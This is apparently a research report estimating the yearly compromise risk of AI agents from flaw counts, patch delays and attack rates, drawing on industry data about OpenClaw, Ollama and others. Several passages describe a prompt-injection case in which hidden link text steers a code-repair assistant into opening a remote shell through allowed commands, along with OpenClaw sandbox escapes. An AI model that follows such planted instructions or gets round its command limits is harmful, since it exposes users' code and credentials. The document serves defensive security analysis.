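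AI may also have made it more common for two parties to find the same flaw. Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger of findings rose from 2 to 1,670, or 4.4% of all findings. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November update, takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws first. This share is only loosely comparable to RAND's 5.7% a year, because Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches and a duplicate entry doesn't show who found the flaw or when. If rediscovery has become more common, a fix is more likely to remove a flaw that attackers already know about. Attackers are also more likely to find a flaw while it waits for a fix, and only 217 of the ledger's 37,966 findings were marked as fixed.

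Depletion of flaws seems most plausible in old, stable programs with enough developers to fix what the tools find. Software for running agents is mostly young and changes quickly, so new flaws may keep replacing the old ones for some time.

### Flaws in agents' own software

Google's researchers counted 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them published in 2026. Half of the 2026 flaws were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents, such as Flowise and Langflow, which implies about 750 in eight months. Another 212 were in software for running models, such as Ollama and vLLM. No single agent uses all the products these totals cover.

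VulnCheck confirmed exploitation of 28 flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. The PDF edition of VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) names 18 affected products, including OpenClaw, Langflow, Flowise and the workflow tool n8n. It also names MCPJam Inspector, which developers use to test tool servers, the programs that connect agents to outside services.

Public records contain less information about proprietary agents. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe attacks their IBM Research team carried out, with permission, on two such products in 2025. One was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs reported bugs in code on GitHub. Anyone who could file a bug report could hide instructions inside a link with no visible text. The project's owner would see nothing odd and ask the assistant to deal with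 the report, and the assistant would read the hidden instructions too.

The assistant's developers had limited it to approved commands, but two of these, sed and find, can start other programs. The testers used them to open a remote connection to the machine that hosted the assistant. From there they reached cloud storage that held copies of the code repositories subscribed to the service.

The other product let users build chatbots from ready-made tools. The testers could run any Python code on its servers, which did little to isolate that code or restrict its internet access. Files also remained between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's data.

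Eykholt and colleagues conclude that both products had weaknesses similar to those in open-source agents, despite stricter development and review. Two products are too few to estimate a rate. But because companies often fix flaws in their online services without requesting a CVE number, estimates of λ from public records are probably too low for agents like these.

An agent can also inherit flaws from the open-source components that its tools use. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 52 cases of known flaws across 49 projects. For each case, they built an input that met the conditions for triggering the flaw and ran a complete agent task. The flaw had a real security effect in 51 cases. In 32 of them, the effect reached the information that the language model reads. For instance, a file-reading tool that fails to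 check paths properly could fetch a private file and pass its contents to the model. In another 15 cases, the effect reached the tool's output, but the software around the model removed it. In the remaining four, the effect never reached the tool's output.

These results support including an agent's components in λ, as well as the agent program. They don't show how many of the flaws matter in normal use, because Ji and colleagues chose inputs to trigger the flaws and did not estimate how often ordinary tasks would trigger them.

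### A plausible range for λ

No source measures λ for a single agent, but the exploited AI products give a starting point. The 28 flaws in 18 products over six months amount to about 3 per product a year. That is too high for a typical product, since the list leaves out every product with no known exploited flaw. If there were 100 comparable products in all, the average would be about 0.6 a year. But an agent also depends on an operating system, a browser and many libraries, which all add to the total.

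The share of flaws that attackers exploit gives another check on the standard example. If that share is VulnCheck's 1.4%, a λ of 4 would require about 290 CVEs a year that affect the agent, compared with about 1,700 if it is Google's 0.23%. The lower number is easy to believe for an agent that uses a browser, given that one Firefox release fixed 271 flaws. The higher one would probably require counting many kernel and library flaws that attackers can't reach through the agent. Both calculations assume that attackers exploit flaws in the agent's components at the same rate as flaws in other software, but the true rate may be higher or lower.

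A range of 0.5 to 10 exploited flaws a year seems reasonable. The low end would suit a small agent with few components and no open connection to the internet, and the high end would suit an agent with a public control panel and many add-ons. If the other inputs of the standard example stayed the same, the one-year risk would be 9% at the low end and 85% at the high end. The evidence is too weak to show that the assumed value of 4 is better than 2 or 6.

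λ may also change quickly. If it started at 4 and grew every six months as fast as exploited flaws did in early 2026, it would reach 4.8 after a year. If it grew as fast as disclosures did, it would reach 8.4.

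## How long fixes take to reach running software

After developers release a fix, the person running an agent has to notice it, perhaps test it, install it and restart the program. The patch delay, D, is the total time this takes, and the standard example assumes 43 days for every flaw. For flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, published medians range from 9 to 87 days, largely because they measure different things. Most of the data come from ordinary software in large organisations.

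### From release to restart

Fixes are hard to notice when a project publishes several a day. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counted 470 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 by 15 May, or almost six a day. Attackers will probably never use most of these flaws, and 73 of the earliest advisories came from one coordinated audit. But few owners can assess six advisories a day, so most must realistically either install every update or fall behind. An owner who skipped a month of updates from mid-April could have missed fixes for more than a hundred flaws.

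Organisations take time to test updates, which can break a working set-up, and many allow changes only during set hours. Installing an update puts the corrected files on disk, but a running process keeps using the copies of the program and its libraries already in memory. On Linux, an update can even delete a library file that a program is using, because the system keeps the old contents until the last process using it ends. The program keeps working, so its owner has no obvious reason to restart it.

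Checking the version number after an update can also mislead the owner. The version command usually starts a second process from the new files, which prints the new number while the old process keeps handling messages. An agent may also consist of several processes. Restarting OpenClaw's Gateway, for instance, might not restart a separate tool server or a browser that the agent controls. A fix to the operating system's kernel normally requires rebooting the machine.

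If an agent restarts once a month for reasons unrelated to updates, an installed fix waits on disk for an average of 15 days before it takes effect. If the 43 days in the standard example covered only the time until installation, the full delay would average 58 days, and the one-year risk would be 63% instead of 53%. A nightly batch job would start using the fix within a day of installation.

Libraries add another delay. Developers commonly pin them, which means recording the exact version of each library they tested, so that every user gets the same code. The pin also keeps a flawed version in place after the library's developers release a fix. The agent's developers have to change the pin and publish a new version of the agent before its owner can install the fix. D starts when the library's fix is released, because attackers can study it from that day.

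A container image is a packaged copy of a program together with its libraries and parts of an operating system. Updating the host machine or restarting the container doesn't change the code in the image. Someone has to build a new image, and the operator has to download it and replace the running container. If the agent's developers take 10 days to adopt a library's fix, the image's maintainer takes 5 days to rebuild it, and the operator takes 15 days to replace the container, D is already 30 days, even if no one was seriously negligent.

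### Why the published medians differ

Verizon's annual report on data breaches found that the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The roughly 13,000 organisations in the data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, down from 38%. Tenable, which contributed data to the report, adds in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that development tools had the highest share of machines still without a fix.

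Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* contains a longer version of an analysis that the security company prepared for Verizon's report. Each case is one KEV flaw on one machine. The analysis follows every case from the day CISA listed the flaw, including those that nobody ever fixed. Each reporting year runs from November to October:

| Days since KEV listing | Still open, 2023–24 | Still open, 2024–25 |
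|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

About 47 million cases, or 9%, remained open, and the open share fell by only 0.7 percentage points between day 280 and day 364. Yet the same analysis gives a median of 9 days from detection to closure.

In October 2026, the credit-rating company Moody's published much longer medians of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The data came from Bitsight, another security company, and covered flaws disclosed in the two years before February 2026.

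These medians count from different starting points. The Qualys median of 9 days counts from when a scanner first found the flaw on a machine, and Verizon also appears to count from detection. Moody's apparently counts from public disclosure, so its median includes any time before the organisation knew it had the flaw. The Qualys median rises to 13 days if counted from the KEV listing.

The figures also differ in how they treat unfixed flaws. The 9-day median excludes cases that were still open at the end. When those are included, the share still open in the table falls below 50% around day 17, compared with a median of 13 days for closed cases measured from the same starting point. Verizon's 43-day figure probably excludes unfixed flaws too. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws, there would be no median time to a full fix across all of them, because fewer than half were fixed.

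Another difference is what counts as a fix. "Fully patched" suggests that an organisation has to repair every affected machine, so it counts as patched only when the last one is fixed. If each machine had a 91% chance of getting the fix within a year, independently of the others, an organisation with 14 affected machines would have a 27% chance of repairing them all in that time, close to Verizon's 26%. Machines in one organisation aren't independent, so the match is partly luck, but the example shows how most individual cases can be closed while most organisations still have something unfixed.

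The type of machine may explain much of the remaining gap. In a separate set of 52 flaws, Qualys found median closure times consistently under 14 days for laptops and other endpoints, where automated patching is common. Servers and network equipment often took months, because updating them required downtime, manual work and waiting for an approved time slot. Bitsight assesses organisations largely from what it can observe over the internet, so the Moody's median probably gives more weight to servers.

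A persistent agent could belong to either group. It may run on a laptop that receives automatic system updates, but those updates may not include the agent. Its work is more like that of Jenkins, a server that runs automated software jobs at any hour. One Jenkins flaw in the set took a median of 63 days to close and an average of 146.

### Why patching fell behind in 2025

Qualys argues that defenders fell behind in 2025 because they had more cases to close, not because they became slower. The number of cases rose by 78% in a year, to 527 million, while the median time to close one stayed at 9 days. About 60% of cases were still open a week after detection in each of the four years studied. Abbasi reports in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that Verizon suggested this might be a "speed of light", or maximum speed, for patching that depends on people's approval.

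The company sells tools that automate patching, so it has a reason to favour this explanation. In its own data, organisations had closed 12% of the cases before CISA listed the flaw, so the limit doesn't constrain everyone. But the pattern fits the queue that Yun and colleagues modelled, and it is evidence against the fixed D in the standard example.

These measurements all predate the surge in disclosures later in 2026. Verizon's data end in October 2025 and Moody's in February 2026. Poireault reports that Microsoft has since broken its record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases. Delays may have grown, unless automation has kept up.

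### OpenClaw's fixes in January and April

OpenClaw's first widely reported flaw, CVE-2026-25253, was in its control panel, a web page for managing the agent. In the attack Kasabji describes in *The OpenClaw security crisis*, the attacker only had to get the owner to open a link. The link told the panel which Gateway address to connect to, and the panel connected without asking and sent the owner's access token to that address. The attacker's page could then reach the real Gateway through the owner's browser, because the Gateway didn't check which website a connection came from. With the token, the attacker could change the agent's settings and run commands on the machine.

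The attack worked even if the Gateway accepted connections only from its own computer, so installations kept off the internet still needed the fix. The developers released it in version 2026.1.29. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* dates the release to 29 January, and Kasabji dates it to 30 January. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates public disclosure of the flaw to 3 February.

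Scans in the following days found mostly old software. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) identified about 17,500 exposed installations on 3 February. Of their control panels, 91% still had one of the product's earlier names, Clawdbot or Moltbot, which is a rough sign of an old version. According to HEAL Security, SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, found that 78% of exposed installations were running older versions.

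These percentages are weaker evidence of neglect than they look. Kasabji reports that the number of exposed installations grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 between 25 and 31 January, so most owners had installed the program only days before the fix and were less than a week behind on 3 February. A later fall in the share of old versions wouldn't prove that these owners had updated, because new users starting with the latest version also lower that share.

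A second set of fixes arrived in April. *Claw Chain* (2026), by the security company Cyera, describes four flaws that Cyera had reported to OpenClaw's developers that month. Two of them let an attacker read or write files, respectively, outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted area where it runs commands. Both worked because the sandbox checked that a file was in a permitted folder and then opened it, so an attacker could replace the file with a link to somewhere else between the two steps.

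The third flaw let commands that had passed a safety check reveal passwords and keys. The fourth let a program on the same machine gain the owner's privileges by claiming to act for the owner. An attacker who had got code into the sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or prompt injection, could combine the flaws to steal credentials, take control of the agent and leave a back door.

Cyera dates the fixes to 23 April, and The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* lists the corrected version as 2026.4.22. Cyera published its description of the flaws on 15 May. By then, an owner who installed updates routinely could have had the fixes for three weeks. An owner who waited for news of a serious flaw had a patch delay of at least 22 days, even if they updated within hours.

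### How many installations are exposed?

Estimates of how many OpenClaw installations outsiders can reach differ by a factor of more than ten. The counts below include one from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and two collected in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Installations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Censys |
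| 3 February | Hunt.io | about 17,500 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Techzine |
| February (peak) | SecurityScorecard | 135,000 | CyberDesserts |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| May | Shodan | about 65,000 | Cyera |
| May | ZoomEye | about 180,000 | Cyera |

Adding the two figures for May gives 245,000, but this counts twice every server that both scanners found. If ZoomEye found every server that Shodan did, the total would be only 180,000. *ASTELD* repeats a higher figure of more than 500,000 without describing how it was obtained.

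Changing the detection method can change a count as much as real growth does. SecurityScorecard found 24,034 installations when it searched for the control panel's page title, and 40,214 after it switched to recognising the panel's icon, according to Techzine. Those 40,214 installations were on only 28,663 addresses.

The number of exposed OpenClaw installations may have hardly changed between February and the end of March. CyberDesserts reports a fall of about 53%, from 135,000 to 63,070, but its March figure comes from a search of only four ports (numbered entry points on a machine), and nearly all the results were on OpenClaw's default port. In early February, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found only 47% of installations on that port and most of the others on the standard ports for websites. If that proportion still held in March, the true total was about 133,000. Even a real fall would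 not show that owners had patched their software, because closing a port removes an installation from the count without changing its software.

The sources disagree just as much about how many of these installations were vulnerable. Kasabji cites a researcher who verified 5,194 of 42,665 as vulnerable, or 12%. SecurityScorecard found 12,812 of 40,214 open to remote code execution, or 32%, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that 63% of the deployments the company observed were vulnerable. Censys found that most exposed panels still required a token, so they weren't open to everyone who could reach them. The counts show that tens of thousands of people had put the program within attackers' reach, but they don't provide an estimate of D.

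### Following the same machines over time

Estimating D requires observing the same installations repeatedly. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own hardware. Ollama is not an agent, but people often install it themselves, and it can run continuously. The researchers scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 addresses with an exposed Ollama server. They also requested each server's version number, which comes from the running program and so reflects the code in use rather than the files on disk.

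For each of five flaws, one study listed the addresses running a version too old to include the fix. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% of these addresses had moved to a fixed version, depending on the flaw. Another 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest still had an old version. Between 882 and 1,796 new addresses per flaw had also appeared with software already out of date.

The overall share of Ollama servers without the fix for one flaw, an authentication bypass, fell from 61% to 41% in two months. Xu and colleagues note that such curves resemble those reported after Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014. In Ollama's case, though, the improvement came mainly from old servers leaving and new ones arriving with later versions. For one remote code execution flaw, whose fix came out in 2024, the unfixed share rose over the year from 7.9%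 to 9.3%.

The study probably understates how often people update. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and an operator who replaces a cloud server may get a new address along with the new software. The scan would then record one server disappearing and another appearing instead of an update. People who leave a server open to the internet without a password may also be less careful than most. But many of the old servers stayed at the same address and never changed version, so the long tail in the corporate data may well be longer for self-hosted software.

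### What the delays do to the risk

The effect of D on the standard example is easy to calculate. The other inputs are still the same assumptions, and every flaw has the delay shown:

| Patch delay (D) | One-year risk |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% |
| 9 days | 14% |
| 17 days | 26% |
| 43 days | 53% |
| 87 days | 75% |

But real delays vary from flaw to flaw, and the slow cases raise the risk. If delays follow the Qualys curve for 2024–25, the one-year risk is about 56%, compared with 26% if every flaw has the curve's median delay of 17 days. This estimate treats the KEV listing date as the release date of the fix and counts no exposure after the first year. The average case on this curve stays open for nearly 70 days in the first year, and about half of that time comes after day 91, from the fifth of cases that are still open then.

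Assuming 43 days therefore gives roughly the same risk as using the corporate data, even though most cases in those data close sooner. For an individual agent, the risk depends on who maintains it. Slow cases probably cluster on the same neglected machines, so an agent that installs updates and restarts every day would be near the top of the table, while one left untouched since installation would be among the slowest cases for every flaw at once.

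## How soon and how often attackers strike

A long patch delay does harm only if an attack on the flaw reaches the agent before the fix is running. That depends on when attacks begin (the attack onset, X) and how often they come (the attack rate, r). An early onset doesn't imply a high rate. A spy agency may use a flaw months before the fix but only against a few targets, while a criminal group may add a year-old flaw to a scanner that tries every address on the internet. Several companies publish figures on onset, but there is much less evidence on the rate.

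### What a negative average means

Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, publishes a measure close to X called the mean time to exploit. It fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). A negative value means that exploitation began, on average, before a patch was available. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) takes the figure as a sign that exploitation before a patch is now routine.

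The mean time from fix to first attack covers only exploited flaws, and the great majority of flaws are not known to have been attacked. A negative mean therefore doesn't show that attackers reach most flaws before the fix. Even among exploited flaws, a few attacks that began long before the fix can make the mean negative. If attackers start exploiting seven flaws 5 days after the fix and three flaws 35 days before it, the mean is −7 days, although most of the attacks began after the fix.

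The standard example assumes that 30% of exploited flaws are zero-days and that attackers have a head start of 7 days on those flaws. Mandiant's figure of 7 days before the fix is a mean across all exploited flaws, whereas the mean in the example is 1.4 days after the fix. Matching Mandiant's mean with the same share of zero-days would require a head start of 35 days.

A larger share of zero-days would have a similar effect. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Greig reports that Google counted 127 exploited flaws in total for 2025. If both counts follow the same rules, about 70% of the exploited flaws that Google knew of were zero-days, and a head start of 12 days would be enough to produce a mean of −7. Google's researchers follow espionage groups closely, so they probably see a higher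 share of zero-days than most owners face.

Either change raises the one-year risk in the standard example from 53% to 58% or 59%. With instant patching, the risk rises more, from 4% to between 15% and 18%.

### Counting from publication

VulnCheck counts from the day a flaw's CVE record is published, which may fall before or after the release of the fix. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026*, examined 884 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. For 28.96% of them, attacks had begun on or before the day of publication, compared with 23.6% in 2024. Garrity notes that some flaws exploited on the day itself are not zero-days. Garrity later gave a breakdown that includes the first half of 2026:

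| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1–31 days after | 9% | 15% |
| 32–365 days after | 26% | 32% |
| 1–2 years after | 10% | 11% |
| 2–4 years after | 13% | 7% |
| More than 4 years after | 13% | 11% |

The median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, largely because fewer old flaws joined the list. The share more than a year old dropped from 36% to 30%, while the share exploited within the first month barely changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in early 2026. Garrity reads the lower median as a sign that attackers are getting faster, but these figures support that only weakly. Garrity also found that the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at about 200, even though far more flaws were being published.

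VulnCheck's 28% figure covers only flaws already known to be exploited, but people sometimes repeat it as the share of all CVEs that attackers exploit within a day. The headline of an Infosecurity Magazine article, *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), can be misread the same way, although the article itself gives the right denominator. According to VulnCheck (2026), attackers had exploited about 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year, so the share exploited within a day must be smaller.

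*Decoding the Accelerated Cyber Attack Cycle* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, gives much shorter times. The median time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalog fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025, and the mean fell from 61.0 to 28.5. Each year's figures seem to cover only flaws disclosed that year, which would leave out any flaw that attackers first exploit years later. Flaws published in December would also have had only weeks to reach the list. On the other hand, attacks start earlier than these figures suggest, because CISA lists a flaw only after attacks have begun.

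Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. That is 0.8% of the roughly 18,100 disclosed. The measures therefore answer different questions:

| Source | Flaws included | Days counted | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited flaws | From fix to exploitation | Mean of −7 (estimate) |
| VulnCheck | Flaws of any age, first known to be exploited that year | From CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 29% at 0 or earlier, median of 120 |
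| Rapid7 | Apparently only exploited flaws disclosed that year | From publication to KEV listing | Median of 5.0, mean of 28.5 |

The standard example looks pessimistic compared with VulnCheck's data, because it assumes that all attacks on n-days start on day 5. Suppose that onset follows the breakdown for early 2026, and that each fix comes out on the day the flaw is published. Attacks on the 23% of flaws attacked by the day of publication still start 7 days before the fix, attacks on the 15% attacked within a month start on day 16, and attacks on the rest start only after the agent gets the fix on day 43. The one-year risk is then 25% instead of 53%. The true figure would probably be higher, because attacks can go on for some time before anyone reports them.

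### More attacks on published flaws

Greig reports, citing Google's data, that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. Google's researchers attributed the increase to rapid attacks on selected high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

Zero-days were also rising by the end of that period. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025 (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). One month could be an outlier, but the count suggests that n-days may not explain the whole increase.

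Attacks can build up within days of a flaw's disclosure, as happened with CVE-2026-1731 in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Greig reports that an autonomous research agent from Hacktron AI found the flaw, which was disclosed in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more had joined by the end of the seventh day. Between them, the six groups stole data, gained higher privileges and installed malware, including cryptocurrency miners. An operator who took a week to install the fix may have been exposed to all six.

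The same build-up can follow a zero-day. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server that at least two groups exploited before a patch existed and three more exploited after patches came out in July 2025. Bilge and Dumitraş found the pattern on a larger scale in their 2012 study of zero-days, where the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000 once a flaw became public.

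### From patch, or rumour, to attack

When developers release a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was repaired, then attack anyone who still has the old version. This used to take skilled work, and nobody did it for most flaws. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder et al., 2020) found that only about 4% of CVEs had public exploit code within a year of publication.

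Language models reduce the effort needed to turn a patch into an exploit. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent that Google found on an attacker's exposed server. The system compared popular web applications before and after each patch announcement, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it, without anyone approving the steps. The server also held data stolen from victims. Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind against real targets.

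Google's researchers think attackers may gain more from using models on published flaws than from using them to find zero-days, because a patch limits how much code the model has to examine. But models can also help with zero-days. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes a zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use on a large scale.

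Attackers may not even need a patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of it, before the public patch was available. Open-source developers often discuss a fix, or publish the changed code, before they release a new version. If attackers can work from such hints, X may be negative even for a flaw that no attacker knew about until the developers began to fix it. This matters for OpenClaw and similar agents because their code is public.

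Some evidence points the other way. Markovic mentions many AI-written exploits that are "claimed to work but don't", and Google's researchers say the automated attack tools leave traces that make them easier to catch. Mandiant concluded that AI was not the direct cause of most break-ins in 2025. VulnCheck's count of early exploitation held steady, but it ends in June 2026, before most of the cases described here.

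Faster attacks matter most to people who patch quickly. If attacks on n-days in the standard example began on day 1 instead of day 5, the one-year risk would rise only from 53% to 55%, because a 43-day patch delay leaves the agent exposed for weeks in either case. With a 5-day patch delay, the same change would raise the risk from 7% to 12%.

### Attacks per exposed machine

We can't calculate the rate r from reports on break-ins alone. Kutscher reports that 32% of intrusions in 2025 began with an exploit, and Rapid7 reports 24.6% for its own cases. Both figures cover only successful break-ins, and a rate also requires the number of exposed systems that attackers didn't get into. Honeypots, which are decoy machines with no legitimate users, come closer to measuring r because they record everything that strangers send them.

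For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama servers, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university, for 84 days from 29 June 2026. Together the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 requests per decoy per day.

Very few of these requests were attacks. About 79% only asked for information such as the software version or the list of models. Most of the others were trivial prompts, such as simple sums, probably sent to test whether the server worked. Elzer and colleagues also recorded about 100 requests meant to make a decoy read private files, contact internal services or connect to an unknown outside server. That is roughly one every three days per decoy. A few other requests contained code to mine cryptocurrency.

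Even a rate of one attempt every three days is probably well above r, because one attacker can send a dozen attempts within seconds, some only test for a weakness, and each works only on a server with the matching flaw. At the standard example's rate of 0.005 a day, the four decoys together would have received one or two working attacks per flaw during the study. The data seem compatible with that rate and with one ten times higher.

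The study suggests that running an exposed service for only part of the day will not keep it from being found. The decoys received a request about every 100 seconds on average, so a server that was on for one hour a day would have received about 36. The traffic was uneven, though. Half of the addresses that contacted a decoy sent it no more than two or three requests, while one sent more than 60,000. Elzer and colleagues suspect that some visitors found their targets through search engines that index internet-connected machines. If so, attackers could return to a listed server whenever they had a new exploit, and a machine that was off when the search engine scanned might not be listed.

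Decoys that imitate agents are rarer. Elzer and colleagues cite one system, HIVE-AI, that imitated five AI services at a single site, including an agent called ClawBot. In 20 days it received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses, or about 830 a day across all five services. Its developers classed these as attack requests, but they were testing a defence, not measuring how often attackers strike, so the total is a poor guide to r.

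A smaller set of decoys imitated OpenClaw's control panel. James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) logged 42 events from eight addresses on 24 May, 33 of them from the same address, and seven events from five addresses on another day. All 49 were generic probes, with no password guessing and nothing of high severity. Two days from one person's log are weak evidence, but they fit the larger study, where nearly all the traffic was also people or programs looking around.

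Attackers do exploit flaws in agent software. VulnCheck runs decoys, which it calls canaries, that contain real vulnerable software. Garrity reports that in the first half of 2026 the canaries recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 exploited flaws in AI products, compared with 61 of the 495 exploited flaws overall. The share may be higher for AI products only because of which products VulnCheck chose to run. On canaries running the agent framework Langflow, attackers got in through two flaws, neither of which CISA had listed. They installed cryptocurrency miners, tried to reach other machines and collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude.

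### Attacks that come all at once

Attacks can come in bursts that an average rate doesn't show. In late August 2026, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, before the flaws were public. Riley reports that security researchers then used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. A mass campaign followed on the fourth day, apparently using exploits also built with AI. According to GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, the campaign hit 440 servers in 48 countries and compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

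The standard example's rate of one attack every 200 days would have been far too low for a PaperCut server that was online and unpatched on that day, though it might have been too high a few weeks earlier. The number of groups attacking the BeyondTrust flaw also rose from one to six within days. The curve that Shaffer and Voicu fitted to the KEV catalog suggests that the rate may later fall again.

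If attackers use zero-days sparingly before disclosure, assuming a constant attack rate overstates the risk a defender cannot avoid. If the attack rate on zero-days in the standard example were a hundredth of its normal value until the fix came out, instant patching would leave a one-year risk of 0.04% instead of 4%. The lower rate would apply to flaws that spies reserve for a few valuable targets, but not to a flaw like PaperCut's if a mass campaign began before the fix.

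### Agents that only fetch content

Honeypots measure attacks on services that accept connections from strangers, which an agent doesn't have to do. Censys notes that OpenClaw is designed to run locally or behind a protected connection, although many owners have put it on the open internet. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026) points out that this exposure lets strangers identify the program, test it for weaknesses and try to guess its access token. An agent that makes only outgoing connections doesn't appear in internet scans, so the hundreds of daily requests in the Ollama study would not reach it.

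Attacks can still reach such an agent through what it reads. A web page may exploit a flaw in the agent's browser, and an email attachment may exploit one in the library that opens it. The attack on OpenClaw's control panel came through a link that the owner opened. For these routes, r depends less on how many scanners are active than on how much the agent reads and who can supply that content.

There seem to be no good measurements of this rate. For illustration, if an agent reads 200 emails, web pages and files a day, and one in 40,000 contains a working attack on a particular flaw, r is 0.005 a day, as in the standard example. An agent that reads only messages from a few known colleagues could have a far lower rate, while one that browses unfamiliar websites or accepts email from anyone could have a higher one. The number of hours an agent runs each day hardly affects the rate, since a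 nightly batch job may read the same 200 items as an agent that runs continuously.

For an agent with an open port, the evidence suggests that 0.005 a day is reasonable or somewhat low, at least for a flaw that attackers exploit widely. For an agent that only fetches content, there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it is too high or too low. This uncertainty about r affects the one-year risk more than any dispute about onset does. In the standard example, the different readings of X put that risk between about 25% and 59%, while changing r tenfold in either direction moves it between 8% and 97%.

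## What patch schedule the data support

An owner controls the patch delay, D, more directly than any other input to the standard example. All three columns of risks below vary D. The first changes nothing else, the second also starts attacks on n-days on day 1 instead of day 5, and the third keeps the day 5 start but raises the share of zero-days from 30% to 70%.

| Patch delay (D) | Standard example | N-day attacks from day 1 | 70% zero-days |
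|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| 14 days | 22% | 26% | 28% |
| 3 days | 5.7% | 8.3% | 12.8% |
| 1 day | 4.6% | 4.6% | 10.4% |
| 0 days | 4.0% | 4.0% | 9.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from cutting the patch delay from 43 days to 3. Each day of delay after day 5 leaves the agent exposed to all four of the year's exploited flaws. Before day 5, a day of delay adds exposure only to the zero-days, so removing it reduces exposure by about 30% as much.

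If attacks on n-days begin on day 1, the turning point moves to day 1 too, and going from three days to one nearly halves the risk. More zero-days raise every figure in the column, including the risk that patching can't remove.

All three columns use a rate of 0.005 attacks a day, which is much too low for a flaw under mass attack. DiMolfetta (2026), in *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*, reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had seen millions of attempts to exploit flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. US agencies had issued an urgent warning the day before. Most attempts probably never reached a vulnerable server. But if one working attack a day reached an exposed component from day 1, a three-day delay in patching would mean an 86% chance of compromise, while a one-day delay would avoid those attacks.

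### From a schedule to a delay

Owners control D only indirectly, through how often they check for updates and how long they take to install them. If an agent checks every C days and fixes come out at random times, a fix waits C/2 days on average for the next check. Installation, including any tests and the restart, takes another l days. The average delay is therefore l + C/2, and the longest is l + C.

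| Check | Installation lag (l) | Average delay | Longest delay | One-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2 hours | 0.6 days | 1.1 days | 4.4% |
| Weekly | 1 day | 4.5 days | 8 days | 7.3% |
| Every 30 days | 3 days | 18 days | 33 days | 27% |

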